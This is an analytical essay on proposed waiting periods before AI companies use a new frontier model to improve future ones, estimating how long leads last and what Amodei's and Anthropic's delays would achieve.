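In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a federal law to slow AI's contribution to its own development. The law would make companies wait before using a much more capable frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

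Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company says that delay helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The table compares these periods, and two others, with how long a lead is likely to last. The last column uses the 104-day average lead between closed developers and assumes a constant rate and no delay.

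| Step | Length | No open-weight model has matched the leader by then | No other company has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | near 100% | 87% |
| Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | near 100% | 67% |
| Amodei's proposal, short version | 60 days | near 100% | 56% |
| Amodei's proposal, long version | 90 days | 63% | 42% |
| Project Glasswing's head start | 143 days | 33% | 25% |
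| A waiting period suggested by the AI Futures Project | 9 months | 10% | 7% |

The waiting period is meant to keep a lead from speeding up the leader's own research. If rivals copy at a constant rate, a 14-day wait would cover about 13% of the total time leaders spend in front, a 60-day wait about 44%, and a 90-day wait about 58%. Amodei's proposal would therefore remove much of the head start that early access gives in a typical lead. It would do little about a two-year lead, because the company could use its model for research after the first two or three months.

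A company that waits alone also takes a risk. There is a 58% chance that a rival matches it by day 90, and that rival may already be using its own model for research. Amodei writes that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law binding all American companies would remove most of this disadvantage at home, but it would not bind foreign developers. There is a 37% chance that a downloadable model of the same standard appears within three months. Within nine months the chance is 90%, so during a wait that long, developers outside the law could usually do research with an equivalent model while the original leader was still waiting.

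The proposal also delays progress less than one might expect, because research continues with the previous model. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. In the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay slows progress by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find a delay of about four months for superintelligence. They contrast this with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from slowing down.

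Anthropic's 14-day version is even easier to criticize. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a runaway lasting six more generations of Claude. At 14 days each, the waits would total twelve weeks.

A waiting period also needs a clear starting date. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company file a digital fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. The legal minimum wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The filings would also give a few trusted people a dated record of unreleased models, which the public lacks.

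### Planning for short and long leads

A defence plan that takes five months, the average lead, would finish too late about 70% of the time. Defenders can't use spare months from a long lead to make up for a short one.

How early to finish depends on the costs. Suppose each month of finishing late costs *L*, and each month of finishing before the lead ends costs *H*, because hurrying is expensive. Moving the deadline slightly later saves *H* if the lead turns out to be longer than the plan and costs *L* if it turns out to be shorter. At the best deadline the two balance, so

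chance of finishing late = *H*/(*H* + *L*).

If being late is nine times as bad as rushing, defenders should accept a 10% chance of being late, which means finishing in 2.2 months. If the two are equally bad, they should aim for the median, about 3.6 months. For a threat like an attack on hospitals, being late is surely much worse than rushing, so defenders should base the deadline on the short end of the distribution. The fixed delay is therefore the most useful number for them to measure more accurately.

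Someone worried about one company gaining too much power needs to know how likely a long lead is. A three-month monopoly on automated hacking gives a company little time to turn it into lasting control over markets or governments, but a two-year monopoly might give it enough, especially if the lead speeds up the company's own research. For this concern, the lead ends when the first rival company catches up, even if only with an internal model, because a rival can limit the leader's power with a model it never releases.

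With a constant rate, about 3% of leads over rival companies last more than a year, and fewer than 0.1% last more than two. With the uncertain rate (again *k* = 3, and the same 104-day average), 5% last more than a year and 1.1% more than two. Those 5% of leads make up about 30% of all the time that any company spends alone in front. If a company's power grows more than proportionally with the length of its lead, they account for an even larger share of the danger.

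If a lead has lasted a year without a match, the chance that it lasts another year is 23% under the uncertain rate, compared with 3% if the rate is constant and known. A government could therefore prepare its response in advance and act only when a lead passes, say, nine months, as about one in twelve would under the uncertain rate. To know when that happens, it would need information from inside the companies. Amodei's proposed law would require them to admit independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, who could compare unreleased models long before any public scores were available.
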